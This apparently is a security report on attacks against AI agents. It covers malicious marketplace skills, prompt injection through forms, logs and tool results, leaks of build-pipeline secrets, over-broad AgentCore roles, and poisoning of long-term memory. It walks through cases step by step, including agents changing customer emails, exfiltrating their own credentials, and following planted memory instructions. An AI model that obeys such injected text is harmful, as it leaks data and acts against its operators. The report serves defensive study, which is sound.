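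Accounts differ on whether the user or the agent ran the malicious program. Koi describes users following the installation instructions. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* says the skill files told the agent to download and run the program. Both could have happened, since an agent with a command line can carry out a setup step as readily as its owner can. If the user ran the program, the attack was a traditional scam on a new kind of website and tells us little about how models behave.

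The published counts differ because they cover different things:

| Count | Who gives it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 300 | Help Net Security | The ClawHavoc campaign on one marketplace |
| 335 | Koi | ClawHavoc skills in the audit of 2,857 |
| 341 | Koi | All malicious skills in that audit, including six that used other methods |
| 824 | Koi | All malicious skills found by February 16, when ClawHub had more than 10,700 |
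| 1,184 | Antiy CERT, as reported in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* | Skills attributed to twelve publisher accounts by February 5, including 677 from one account |

The larger count in the last two rows is the earlier one, so growth can't explain the gap. Antiy CERT, a Chinese security team, grouped skills by publisher, so its figure may include skills that Koi had not classed as malicious or that ClawHub had already removed. All five figures are counts of skills, not of the people who installed them.

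Some larger reported percentages refer to flaws rather than attacks. *SoK* reports that Snyk, another security company, found at least one security flaw in 36.8% of published skills. Saha and colleagues report that Snyk found critical issues in 13.4% of the skills it audited. Many of these flaws could be honest mistakes.

Koi's first audit found that about 12% of the skills on ClawHub were malicious, compared with 0.16% of skills in the study by Liu and colleagues. ClawHub was under active attack, and it was small and new enough that a few accounts could fill a large part of it. The lower figure comes from much larger indexes of GitHub repositories and stricter rules for confirming that a skill is malicious. Neither figure is a good estimate of the risk a company takes when it installs a particular skill.

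### From personal machines to cloud roles

Marta Janus and Jim Simpson of the AI security company HiddenLayer expect these attacks to move into businesses. In *The Next AI Supply Chain Risk* (2026), they point out that developers' computers hold cloud keys and tokens for automated build systems, which could give an attacker a way into production. An attacker who stole these would gain the identity of a developer or build system, which may be very valuable, but would not have taken over an agent's role.

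The known cases of malicious skills mostly involve personal machines, so what one could do inside a hosted agent has to be inferred from how the platforms work. The virtual machine that runs the retailer's support agent has no browser passwords or cryptocurrency wallets to steal, but a script bundled with a skill could fetch the execution role's credentials just as the order-lookup tool does. The script could fetch them again in every session, so neither expiry nor rotating the keys would accomplish much until somebody removed the skill.

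A fake installation step like ClawHavoc's would work differently here because no user sits at the agent's command line. On AgentCore, the agent has a command shell and could follow the step itself. The model might refuse, or an approval rule might stop it. But if the agent runs unattended with no approval rule, no person would see the step and question why a returns procedure needs a new program.

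Shared skills make the problem larger. Suppose the retailer adds a skill for formatting reports to all twelve of its agents. An attacker who controls that skill can reach every agent that loads it, and doesn't need to know which one has the most useful permissions. The finance agent might load it every day and the support agent hardly ever. If each agent has its own role, the attacker could use several roles through one file.

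Some of the marketplace tricks probably matter less in a company. An administrator who picks skills when deploying an agent is less exposed to manipulated search rankings than an assistant that installs the top result on request. Nobody has good figures on this. Liu and colleagues did not cover private repositories or company deployments, and they warn that their results may not apply there.

### Vetting skills

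ClawHub responded to the February findings by adding two automatic checks, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal and its own ClawScan. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that the marketplace had not blocked. ClawHub deleted them and banned the accounts, and on June 1 it announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills. The five skills were real, but Palo Alto Networks now sells Koi's product for controlling AI software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that marketplace checks are not enough.

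One of them contained no malware. It offered advice on banks and brokerages. Each time it was used, it had the agent download a list of products from the publisher's website and recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. A malware scanner has little to detect in such a skill. Janus and Simpson argue that reviewers have to examine what a skill would make the agent do, as well as check for harmful code.

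Automatic scanners also disagree with each other. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites a study of 67,453 ClawHub submissions in which only one of three scanners had flagged more than 80% of the suspicious skills, and all three agreed on 0.69%. We can't tell from the disagreement alone whether the scanners were missing attacks or raising false alarms. Malicious skills can also evade install-time scanners. In the tests by Saha and colleagues, they avoided a blocking verdict in 36.5% to 100% of cases.

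A newer approach, in *SkillScreen* (2026), scores each skill's text before use and sends high-scoring skills to a human reviewer. It covers the SKILL.md file and leaves bundled code to other tools. One of its evaluations avoids dividing skills with the same underlying structure between the training and test sets. This is a sensible precaution when a single publisher can produce 85 skills from one template, since a detector could otherwise do well just by recognising copies.

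#### Signing and pinned versions

Janus and Simpson recommend that publishers cryptographically sign skills, including their bundled scripts, so that the harness could reject copies altered in transit. A signature would have stopped the doctored presentation skill from passing as the original publisher's work, if users had checked it. But a signature only proves who published a skill, not that the skill is safe. The ClawHavoc publishers could have signed their own skills, and in July 2025 an outsider got destructive instructions into an official release of Amazon's Q coding extension.

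Pinning a version keeps the agent on the exact version somebody reviewed. *Cloak and Detonate* (2026) suggests recording a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the skill's files) during the scan and checking it again before each run. This would break skills that update themselves, which seems acceptable for an agent with access to customer data. AgentCore's settings for a Git source don't include a version, so the retailer could copy the reviewed skill into its own storage bucket and let very few people change it. Pinning wouldn't have helped with the financial-advice skill, because the publisher could change the list on the website without changing the skill's files.

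Removing a bad skill from its marketplace doesn't remove copies of it elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found that credentials developers had deleted from 107 original repositories were still present in more than 50 independent copies. One malicious payload had spread to 70 repositories under 15 different skill names. A company therefore needs its own record of which agents use which skills, so it can act when a marketplace removes a skill.

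#### Running the skill first

*Cloak and Detonate*, by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, describes SkillDetonate, a system that tests a skill by running it in a sandbox. An ordinary agent follows the skill, including any new instructions the skill creates while running. When the agent or a script tries to read a sensitive file, the system returns a harmless marker instead of the secret, then tracks the marker through files, programs and the model's input. If data connected to the marker goes to an unapproved network address, SkillDetonate reports a leak. It also reports skills that write outside their permitted folders or run programs from untrusted sources.

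SkillDetonate caught 97% of a set of synthetic attacks. The rate fell to 94.8% when the researchers added attacks disguised by a method they had not designed the system to handle. The system wrongly flagged harmless skills in three of 150 tests, a false-alarm rate of 2%, but with so few mistakes the true rate could easily be twice as high.

The detection rate for real malicious skills was 87%. The researchers began with 703 skills and kept the 622 whose harmful effects they could reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. Counting the other 81 as misses would lower the rate to about 77%. In most misses, the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't follow it, so there was nothing to observe. A different model, or the same model on another day, might follow it. Other misses involved skills that needed a server that had shut down or an account that the sandbox didn't have.

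How useful these rates are depends on how common malicious skills are. In a marketplace like ClawHub at the time of Koi's first audit, SkillDetonate would catch about 298 of the 341 malicious skills and wrongly flag about 50 harmless ones. In the collection that Liu and colleagues studied, it would catch about 137 of the 157 confirmed cases and wrongly flag nearly 2,000 others, or about 14 false alarms for each real catch. A registry of that size would need many reviewers to check the flagged skills, but a company that installs twenty skills a year could have someone read every one that is flagged.

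Each SkillDetonate test takes about two and a half minutes, compared with 21 seconds for the static scanner in the same study. On real, undisguised skills, the scanner caught 98.6% and SkillDetonate caught 87.6%. It therefore makes sense to run the scanner first and then use SkillDetonate to test whatever passes.

A company vetting skills for cloud agents would also have to make the sandbox resemble the cloud. As described, SkillDetonate places its markers in sensitive files, but an agent on AgentCore gets its role's credentials from a network address. The sandbox would need a decoy metadata service with fake credentials, and probably imitations of the agent's business tools. Without these, a skill written to steal from an orders database would have no database to read, and the test might pass it as harmless.

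## Prompt injection: instructions that reach a running agent

An attacker who can't install a skill can still put instructions in text the agent reads while it works. The retailer's support agent reads chat messages, order records, delivery notes and the carrier's tracking pages, and strangers write much of that text. The operations team can check a skill before installing it, but they can't check every customer message before the agent reads it, because reading those messages is the agent's job.

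### Who can write to an agent

| Channel | Who can write to it | What has to happen before the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Anyone, if the agent is public; staff, if it is internal | Nothing more, because the message itself starts the agent |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Nothing, if the agent handles new mail automatically; otherwise a user asks about the inbox |
| Tickets, web forms and customer records | Anyone who can file a ticket or fill in a form | Often an employee's routine question |
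| Web pages | The site's owner, and anyone who can post a comment or review there | The agent opens the page, often by its own choice |
| Shared files and calendar invitations | Anyone who can share a file or send an invitation | A user asks about a related subject |
| Code repositories | On a public project, anyone with an account | Nothing, if an automated job starts the agent |
| Logs | Anyone whose requests or errors a system records | Somebody asks the agent to review the log, or a schedule starts it |
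| Other agents' messages | Anyone who has already steered the sending agent | Usually nothing |

None of the attacks in the table requires the victim to open a suspicious link or approve anything that looks dangerous. Security companies call such attacks "zero-click", although the victim often asks the agent an ordinary question.

Zenity demonstrated several of these channels at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*. One attack targeted Salesforce Einstein, an assistant for sales staff. The attacker filled in a form on the victim company's website, which added a record containing instructions to the customer database. When a sales representative later asked for their latest cases, Einstein read the record and changed every customer's email address to one at a domain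 the attacker controlled. The company's messages to its customers would then have gone to the attacker first. Salesforce had fixed the flaw by the time of the conference, but web forms that feed a customer database are a normal part of doing business, and the retailer's delivery note is a similar channel.

Logs can carry malicious instructions even though only the company's own systems write to them, because those systems copy in text from outsiders. Adversa AI's *Top AI coding agent security resources* (2026) describes an attack called GhostJacking, in which a web firewall blocks a malicious request and records it word for word. When someone later asks an agent to review the blocked traffic, the agent follows the instructions in the record. The attack worked 90% of the time against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a vendor-recommended setup.

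When agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that a single compromised agent can spread malicious instructions through the group this way. The survey covers 116 papers and traces every attack on agents' use of tools to misplaced trust, though one person did all the classifying.

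### Why models confuse instructions and data

The markers that separate the parts of a model's input are tokens, like the text between them. A well-built harness can stop outsiders from inserting false markers, so the model usually has accurate information about where each part begins. But the markers only influence the model's prediction of what comes next. Nothing in the calculation stops the words inside a tool result from influencing that prediction too, and the agent needs those words to answer the question.

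Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers solved SQL injection by sending the command and the text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no separate input for text that it must not treat as a command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

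Deciding what belonged in a separate input would be hard anyway, because the same words can be an instruction or information, depending on who wrote them and what the user wants. "Leave the parcel with a neighbour" is an instruction to the courier and information to the support agent. If an employee asks an assistant to follow the steps in an attached document, that request makes the document's text a legitimate instruction.

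Developers respond by training models to rank instructions by source. The operator's instructions come first, then the user's, and then text from tools and documents. The training examples include conflicts between these sources, and the model gets a reward for following the higher-ranked one. A trained model is much more likely to ignore an instruction on a web page to forward somebody's email. But this tendency is learned, so an attacker can search for wording or situations that the training didn't cover.

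Microsoft also labels untrusted input so that the model can recognise it more easily, a technique called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, dismisses training, statistical filters and written instructions to the model as "an imaginary boundary". That seems too strong given how much these defences have reduced attacks' success rates, but he is right that none of them makes an action impossible.

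Ranking instructions by source also protects some agents better than others. If a finance director's assistant reads a malicious email, the email ranks below the director's request. In the retailer's chat window, the attacker is the user, so their message ranks above the order records and below only the operator's instructions. Those instructions therefore have to cover whatever the attacker thinks of asking.

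The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The security writer Bruce Schneier says in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) that preventing it is impossible in general, but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases".

### Success rates measured in 2026

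The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on the tests it ran on Claude Fable 5.1 before releasing the model on September 1. One test used a benchmark of indirect prompt injection that Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, created with model developers and British and American government institutes. Gray Swan had held public competitions to attack models, and it selected 1,804 attacks that worked across several of them. The attacks try to cause serious harm, such as stealing private data or making a payment, in 37 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and control of a computer through its screen.

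The table combines results from this card and Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5. The percentages show how often an attacker succeeded at least once within the given number of attempts.

| Model | Card | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | September | not given | 9.2% |
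| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | July | not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July | not given | 43.9% |

Opus 5 appears twice because Gray Swan changed the benchmark. The September edition had nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, and Opus 5's 15-attempt rate rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. The rates are therefore useful for comparing models within one edition, but they don't give the probability that a real attack will succeed.

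The comparison between companies is also imperfect. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their protections against prompt injection, but with the filters that block dangerous requests about subjects such as hacking. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra protection. Anthropic chose to publish the results, in which its own models did better than the others.

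Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were in scenarios where the agent controlled a screen, with a 4.1% success rate within 15 attempts. The rate was 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use, which is the closest match to the retailer's agent. These rates are encouraging, but people had developed the attacks against other models, and an attacker targeting a particular agent would adjust the attack until it worked.

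Anthropic therefore also used Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained it on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it against newer ones. For browser use, Anthropic took attacks that had worked against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. These are the results for Fable 5.1:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Success rate, no added safeguards | Success rate, added safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, added safeguards |
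|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older version of Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Screen control | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

In the coding and screen tests, the added safeguards were probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The browser test also used a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic runs these safeguards in its own products, but an agent that a company builds on someone else's platform may not have them.

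The coding results are due to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead of Fable 5.1 when one of Anthropic's filters judges a request too close to hacking. In the test with the stronger Shade, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The filter had sent requests to a model that is easier to inject, so the relevant rate for an operator is that of the whole service, including any fallback model.

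Attack success rates against Opus 5 depend heavily on the test. The Decoder's headline about browser-based injection is based on a 0% success rate across 129 browser scenarios with safeguards on. In September, the stronger Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 90.93% of coding attempts without probes and 18.21% with them. Anthropic considers this test deliberately generous to the attacker, since real attackers don't usually know the exact target and risk detection with each attempt. These limits apply less to attacks on a public support agent, because anyone can study its responses by sending a few messages, and an attacker looks much like any other new visitor.

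Other developers have published less. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared their safety documents in spring 2026. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks through connected services, and Google published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since added results for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks typed into the chat and higher rates for attacks through tools and outside content.

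### Why a low rate still matters

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and no attempt affects another. The probability that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, and the probability that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. It passes 50% at the 69th attempt and reaches about 95% after 300. If a developer cuts *p* to 0.1%, the chance is about 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. PYMNTS described an earlier 1% rate that Anthropic reported as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

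Real attempts aren't independent, and the measured rates usually rise more slowly than the formula predicts:

| Model and test | 1 attempt | More attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan, July 2026 | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control, February 2026 | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan, 2025 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

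The figures for the two older Claude models don't reflect current risk, but they show the pattern over many attempts. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, and the Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

The gap probably exists mainly because an average hides differences between targets. If half of all scenarios have a 2% success rate and the other half can't be attacked, the average is 1%. But after 100 attempts on each, the attacker has succeeded in only about 43% of scenarios, not the 63% that a uniform 1% rate would give, because repeated attempts on the safe half achieve nothing. Similarly, repeating the same text adds little, because text that has failed fifty times against a model will probably fail again.

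Attackers can also succeed more often than the formula predicts. They learn from refusals and change their approach, so *p* can rise over repeated attempts. *p* also depends on the attacker as much as on the model. On the same 40 coding scenarios, longer and more varied training raised Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 56.87%.

An attacker can also make one attempt on each of many agents, so no single victim sees repeated attempts that might raise suspicion. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends an email with hidden instructions to a thousand inboxes. If each agent that summarises its inbox has a 1% chance of following the instructions, the attacker can expect ten successes, and even at 0.1% they can expect one. Dependence between the attempts would not change these averages, but it would make it more likely that nearly all of them fail or that many succeed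 together.

### Secrets exposed in build pipelines

In July 2026, Novee Security, which sells automated security testing, described attacks that used the model only as an entry point. Elad Meged, one of its engineers, examined coding agents in automated build pipelines, which run whenever somebody proposes a change to a program. These pipelines often hold secrets, such as the keys for publishing the finished program. On a public GitHub project, anyone with an account can open a pull request, which is a proposed change with a written description.

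Meged tested Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's agents in the companies' own repositories, using configurations the companies supply or recommend. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* explains what went wrong in Anthropic's case. The pipeline let its agent read a stranger's description before anyone had looked at it. The harness approved commands from the description because they seemed only to read information, then posted the agent's output on the public discussion page by default.

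The harness approved the command and published its output in separate steps, and neither step checked whether what the command read would become public. Each step was reasonable on its own, since reading a file does no harm if the result stays inside the machine, and posting output is useful when it contains only test results. Together, they made the secrets public without the agent having to contact the attacker's computer.

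Anthropic fixed the problem several times, but after each fix Meged found another hole near the new boundary. By the last round, his method needed no outside connection and left nothing in the logs. He argues that paying a reward for each bug encourages a company to treat bugs with a shared cause as separate cases, though he doesn't accuse Anthropic of careless work. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports that an attack on Claude Code through a public GitHub issue exposed GitHub and Anthropic credentials, and that Anthropic eventually assigned the problem an official vulnerability number.

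The harness of Google's Gemini CLI agent failed to enforce a restriction that the operator had set when it ran the command. The chain that Pillar Security described also targeted Gemini CLI. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0 and changed its trust rules for agents that run unattended.

The sandbox in OpenAI's Codex protects a list of file locations. In multi-stage pipelines, one stage could write to a shared folder and the next would load the folder's contents as trusted context. An attacker who influenced the first stage could therefore leave instructions for the second, which might have different permissions.

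Meged recommends that the harness recheck things when it uses them, rather than rely on a label from an earlier stage. Vendors don't always agree that old approvals are a problem. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the security company Mindgard, describes how a user's single approval of a project folder covers every later change to its files, by any contributor. Mindgard reported this to the same three companies in February 2026, and all three closed the report without treating it as a bug.

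Automatic approval has similar limits. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* presents a demonstration in which text spread through a library's source code got Claude Code and Codex to run an attacker's code while they checked the library for security problems. Both agents were in modes that let software approve actions in place of a person.

The credentials in these cases belonged to build pipelines, but the same pattern applies to agents on a service like AgentCore. The retailer's support agent could look up a record because lookups seem safe, then send the result to the chat window because its replies go there.

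### Injection compared with a malicious skill

| | Prompt injection | Malicious skill |
|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | A way to write to something the agent reads | Somebody at the company, or an agent acting for them, has to install the skill |
| How long it lasts | Often one session; longer if the text sits in a record that the agent reads again, or gets into its memory | Every session that loads the skill, until somebody removes it |
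| How many agents it affects | Any agent that reads the text, from one chat session to a thousand inboxes | Any agent that has the skill and loads it, in every company that installed it |
| How hard it is to remove | The owner has to find the text, which could be in any email, ticket or record | The owner can delete a known file, but has to find every agent that has a copy |

Prompt injection is easier to start than an attack through a malicious skill. The visitor in the retailer's chat window needs no account, whereas the author of a malicious skill has to wait for someone to choose it. The skill's advantage is that its instructions come back in each new session, so the attacker doesn't have to resend them.

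A malicious skill also has a better position in the model's input than an injected tool result. AWS's harness treats skills as trusted, so a model that has learned to distrust tool results may have no reason to distrust a skill. Low success rates for prompt injection therefore don't show that a model will resist a malicious skill equally well. Qu and colleagues tested poisoned skills, but they used earlier models and different tasks, so their results can't show how large the difference is.

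An attacker can combine prompt injection with malicious skills. If an agent has permission to install skills, the attacker could inject an instruction to install a malicious one, so that a single successful message would lead to lasting access. The attacker could also use an injected instruction to make a coding agent edit a skill that several other agents share. The altered skill could then continue to load even after the owner found and deleted the original message.

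## How far a hijacked agent's role reaches

Once an attacker can act under the support agent's role, the damage depends mostly on what that role permits. The role may give access only to the support agent's own records, or it may also let the attacker open the records of the retailer's other eleven agents and invoke those agents. A role's reach is everything its holder can read, change or invoke, directly or through other agents.

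### Calculating reach

For an agent *a*, reach is

Reach(*a*) = *P*(*a*) ∪ Reach(*b*₁) ∪ … ∪ Reach(*b*ₖ)

Here *P*(*a*) is the set of action-resource pairs that *a*'s role permits, such as "read" on "the orders table". The agents that *a* may invoke are *b*₁ to *b*ₖ, and ∪ joins the sets without counting anything twice. Since the definition refers to itself, we find an agent's reach by starting with that agent, adding every agent it may invoke, then every agent those may invoke, and stopping when no new ones turn up. Two agents that may invoke each other have the same reach.

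A hijacked agent's reach includes the permissions of the other agents it can call, because each of them acts under its own role. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) describes this in production systems, where an agent that passes on a task receives output produced with the second agent's permissions without being granted those permissions itself. An administrator who reads only the support agent's policy might see that it can invoke the finance agent, but not that the finance agent can access the payroll table.

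The result is an upper bound because an invoked agent may reject the caller, refuse the request, or have tools that don't let a caller use everything its role permits. In Zenity Labs' scenario involving a chief financial officer's assistant, the assistant accepts only the officer's own login, so a general permission to invoke agents wouldn't be enough to start it.

Refusal is probably weak protection for internal agents, though. The retailer's finance agent expects its callers to be staff, so it has no obvious reason to refuse a request for last month's payroll. The attacker's message also reaches the agent as a user request, which models are trained to prioritize over text in a document.

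Some permissions let an attacker act without giving another agent's model a chance to refuse. Running commands in another agent's virtual machine, the route that BeyondTrust examined, bypasses that agent's model. So does running code in one of the custom interpreters that Sonrai Security described. An interpreter with its own role should therefore count as another *b* in the formula.

The formula can also underestimate the attacker's reach. If a role can read a stored key for the carrier's tracking service, the attacker can do whatever that key allows, and the cloud's permission lists don't show what that is. If a role can write to another agent's memory, the attacker may be able to steer that agent without permission to invoke it. The calculation is therefore an upper bound only on what the attacker gets through cloud permissions and invocation.

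### The retailer's twelve agents

Leaving aside the orders table, suppose the support agent needs only to read and write its own memory. That is two action-resource pairs. Now suppose it runs under a default role that permits reading memory, writing memory and invoking, on all twelve agents:

| Action | On the support agent | On the other eleven | Total granted | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read memory | 1 | 11 | 12 | 1 |
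| Write memory | 1 | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| Invoke | 1 | 11 | 12 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 33 | 36 | 2 |

The role grants 36 permissions, 34 of which are excess. An attacker who steals the role's credentials can use the 24 memory permissions directly, because the cloud checks only the role. The attacker can also use the other 12 to invoke agents, but what this achieves depends on how those agents respond.

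An attacker who steers the agent is also limited by the agent's tools. The order-lookup tool wasn't written to open the finance agent's memory, so it can't, even if the role permits it. A command shell removes most of this protection because it lets the agent make calls that no specific tool offers.

The number of excess pairs is a poor measure of the harm they could do. If the retailer removed 33 of the 34 and left only the permission to invoke the finance agent, the support agent's reach would still include everything the finance agent's role permits, even though the policy would look almost perfect.

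If all twelve agents run under the same kind of role, each is as exposed as the least protected one. Outsiders can't message the finance agent, but they could reach its memory by hijacking the support agent, which accepts messages from anyone on the internet and whose role grants access to that memory.

Google's default arrangement can produce excess permissions even when nobody grants anything carelessly, because agents share one service account unless the developer selects separate identities. If each of the retailer's twelve agents needed its own two pairs and an administrator added only those to the shared account, every agent would hold 24 pairs, 22 of them excess, not counting the permissions the account came with. Some agent would need each of those 24, so an administrator checking for unused entries would find none of them to delete.

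Some systems need invocation permissions. Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* covers applications in which several specialised agents work on one task, and describes the communication between them as a new way in for attackers. A coordinating agent in such a system has a wide reach even if its role grants only the permissions it needs.

AWS also checks permission to invoke an agent at the level of the whole agent, not the conversation, so a policy that names the hiring agent can't limit a caller to one recruiter's conversations. AWS warns that AgentCore checks the format of a session identifier but not whether the session belongs to the caller. When one identity calls on behalf of many users, as the retailer's web server does, the customer's own code has to match each user to the right session.

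### AgentCorruption

In AgentCorruption, researchers at Zenity Labs used a chat message to one agent to reach the others in the same AWS account and region (a geographic division of AWS's cloud). They published it on October 8, 2026, to coincide with a talk at the SecTor security conference in Toronto, according to Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026). Zenity described it as a chain of flaws that let one prompt take over all the AgentCore agents in an account and region, but AWS disputes that description.

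*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an attack on a simple agent that the researchers built with the Strands toolkit and a ready-made tool for sending web requests. They asked the agent in the chat to fetch its own credentials from the metadata service and send them to a server they controlled, and it did. The attack also worked when the agent had a command shell. Zenity explained that "anything that can generate outbound traffic" inside the virtual machine could reach the metadata service, so the choice of tool made no real difference.

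AgentCore then used a version of the metadata service, which SC Media identifies as the older IMDSv1, that gave credentials to callers because they were inside the machine. This was inadequate protection because someone in a chat window could request the credentials through the agent, which was inside the machine. In February 2026, AWS made credentials harder to obtain this way.

The demonstration shows that the platform did nothing to stop the requests once the model had agreed to make them. But it used a purpose-built agent, so we can't infer from it how often a production agent would comply. An operator might have told the agent not to make such requests, or given it a web tool that works only with approved addresses.

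The credentials also worked outside AWS's platform, so the rest of the attack didn't depend on the agent. Cornelißen lists the permissions in the default role and what each one opened:

| Permission in the default role | What the researchers did with it |
|---|---|
| List log groups | Found the agents and memory stores in the region |
| Read every container image | Downloaded other agents' images, including their source code |
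| Invoke agents | Called internal agents that were never meant to be public |
| List users, sessions and events in memory | Read private conversations |
| Create and delete events in memory | Altered chat histories and long-term memories |
| Read stored secrets and API keys | Obtained keys for connected services |

A container image is a packaged copy of a program and its files that the platform uses to start an agent. It contains the source code and anything else the developer added, sometimes including passwords.

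The first permission in the table allows an agent to list log groups, which reveals only their names. The researchers used those names as a list of targets, and several of the other permissions would have been harder to use without it. Someone reviewing the policy one line at a time could easily approve this permission because it looks harmless on its own.

The role's permissions also made each other more dangerous in less obvious ways. Zenity Labs' index of its own work, *Security Research*, summarises one of the AgentCorruption posts as covering the reading, deletion and hijacking of private conversations "through chat history tampering". An agent treats chat history as a record of what it and the user have said, so an attacker who changes that history can make it appear that the user has asked for something or that the agent has agreed to it.

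In the retailer's account, the thief would start with the name of every agent. The thief could then read what recruiters had told the hiring agent about candidates, download the finance agent's code, and take the key that the stock agent uses with a supplier. That key would give the thief access outside the AWS account, which narrowing the role would not remove. Spcnet.it says the chain could, in theory, have led to credentials with wider privileges elsewhere in an organisation. That would depend on what the particular company keeps in its agents.

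Spcnet.it also reports no known use of AgentCorruption by real attackers. That is mildly reassuring, though such use could have been hard to spot in the logs.

### Agent God Mode

Unit 42 had already reported much of this excess access to AWS on November 17, 2025, more than five weeks before Zenity's first report, and called it Agent God Mode. Unit 42 studied the AgentCore starter toolkit, a command-line tool that sets up an agent, a memory store, a place to keep the agent's image, and an execution role. The permissions the two teams found overlap heavily, so they may well have examined the same role or close versions of it.

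The toolkit created a separate role for the agent but wrote its policy with wildcards where the names of the agent's own resources should have been. Unit 42 found four groups of permissions that were too broad:

- reading and writing the memory of any agent in the account
- downloading any container image in the account
- running code in any code interpreter
- invoking any agent

The image permission also covered programs unrelated to agents, so in the retailer's account it might have extended to the software behind the website.

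An attacker still needed the identifier of another agent's memory store to read or change that agent's conversations. Unit 42 used the first agent's role to download a second agent's image and found the identifier in a file inside it. Zenity later got memory identifiers from the log listing instead, so restricting access to the images alone would not have kept the identifiers secret. Because several permissions reveal an identifier, requiring it is not a substitute for an access rule.

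With the code-interpreter permission, an attacker could take a less direct route by looking for an interpreter with a more powerful role than the agent's and running code there. Torkura (2026) rightly notes in *AgentCore or AgentSore* that this doesn't always work, since the attacker gains little if every interpreter in the account has a weak role.

Unit 42 assumed the attacker had already compromised an agent and showed how far they could go from there. AgentCorruption later supplied a way to start from a chat window. Torkura, a co-founder of the cloud-security company Mitigant, tested the stage between these two. Mitigant set up two agents in one account, gave the first agent the toolkit's role, and had it attack the second by all four routes.

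The test took about four minutes, mostly to set up the agents, and the attack itself took less than one. A single request for the second agent's memory returned customer-support conversations, revenue figures, identity-verification data and working keys. Mitigant had created the victim agent for the test, so these records are not evidence of what companies keep in agent memory. They do illustrate that one permission can expose several kinds of data at once, because people enter many kinds of information into a chat.

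Mitigant sells this attack simulation as a product, and Unit 42's parent company sells tools for finding excessive permissions. The central finding doesn't depend on trusting either of them, because AWS told Unit 42 that the toolkit's roles had a "flat permission structure" and "should never be used in a production system", and added a warning to its documentation.

### Why planted memories outlast stolen credentials

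The role's temporary credentials expire within hours. Instructions planted in an agent's long-term memory can outlast them, because the cloud checks the credentials only when someone writes to the memory and doesn't apply the credentials' expiry time to the stored text.

On AgentCore, the attack goes through these stages:

1. The attacker uses the stolen credentials to add an event to another agent's memory store, which looks like part of an earlier conversation.
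2. AgentCore processes events into long-term records, such as facts about a user or their preferences. The attacker's instruction becomes part of one.
3. In a later session, the harness retrieves the record and adds it to the model's input.
4. If the model follows the instruction, the victim agent acts on it with its own tools, under its own role and with its own fresh credentials.

By the fourth stage, the attacker no longer needs any credentials. Revoking the stolen credentials stops further writes to memory but does not affect the record already written. The same is true of narrowing the role from which the attack started, because the victim agent is now making the calls.

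According to Cornelißen, Zenity's researchers planted an instruction in agents' memory to visit a web page before every answer and follow what they found there. Because the task was on the page, an attacker could change it the next day without entering the AWS account again. Spcnet.it describes a version in which the agent forwarded its future conversations to the attacker.

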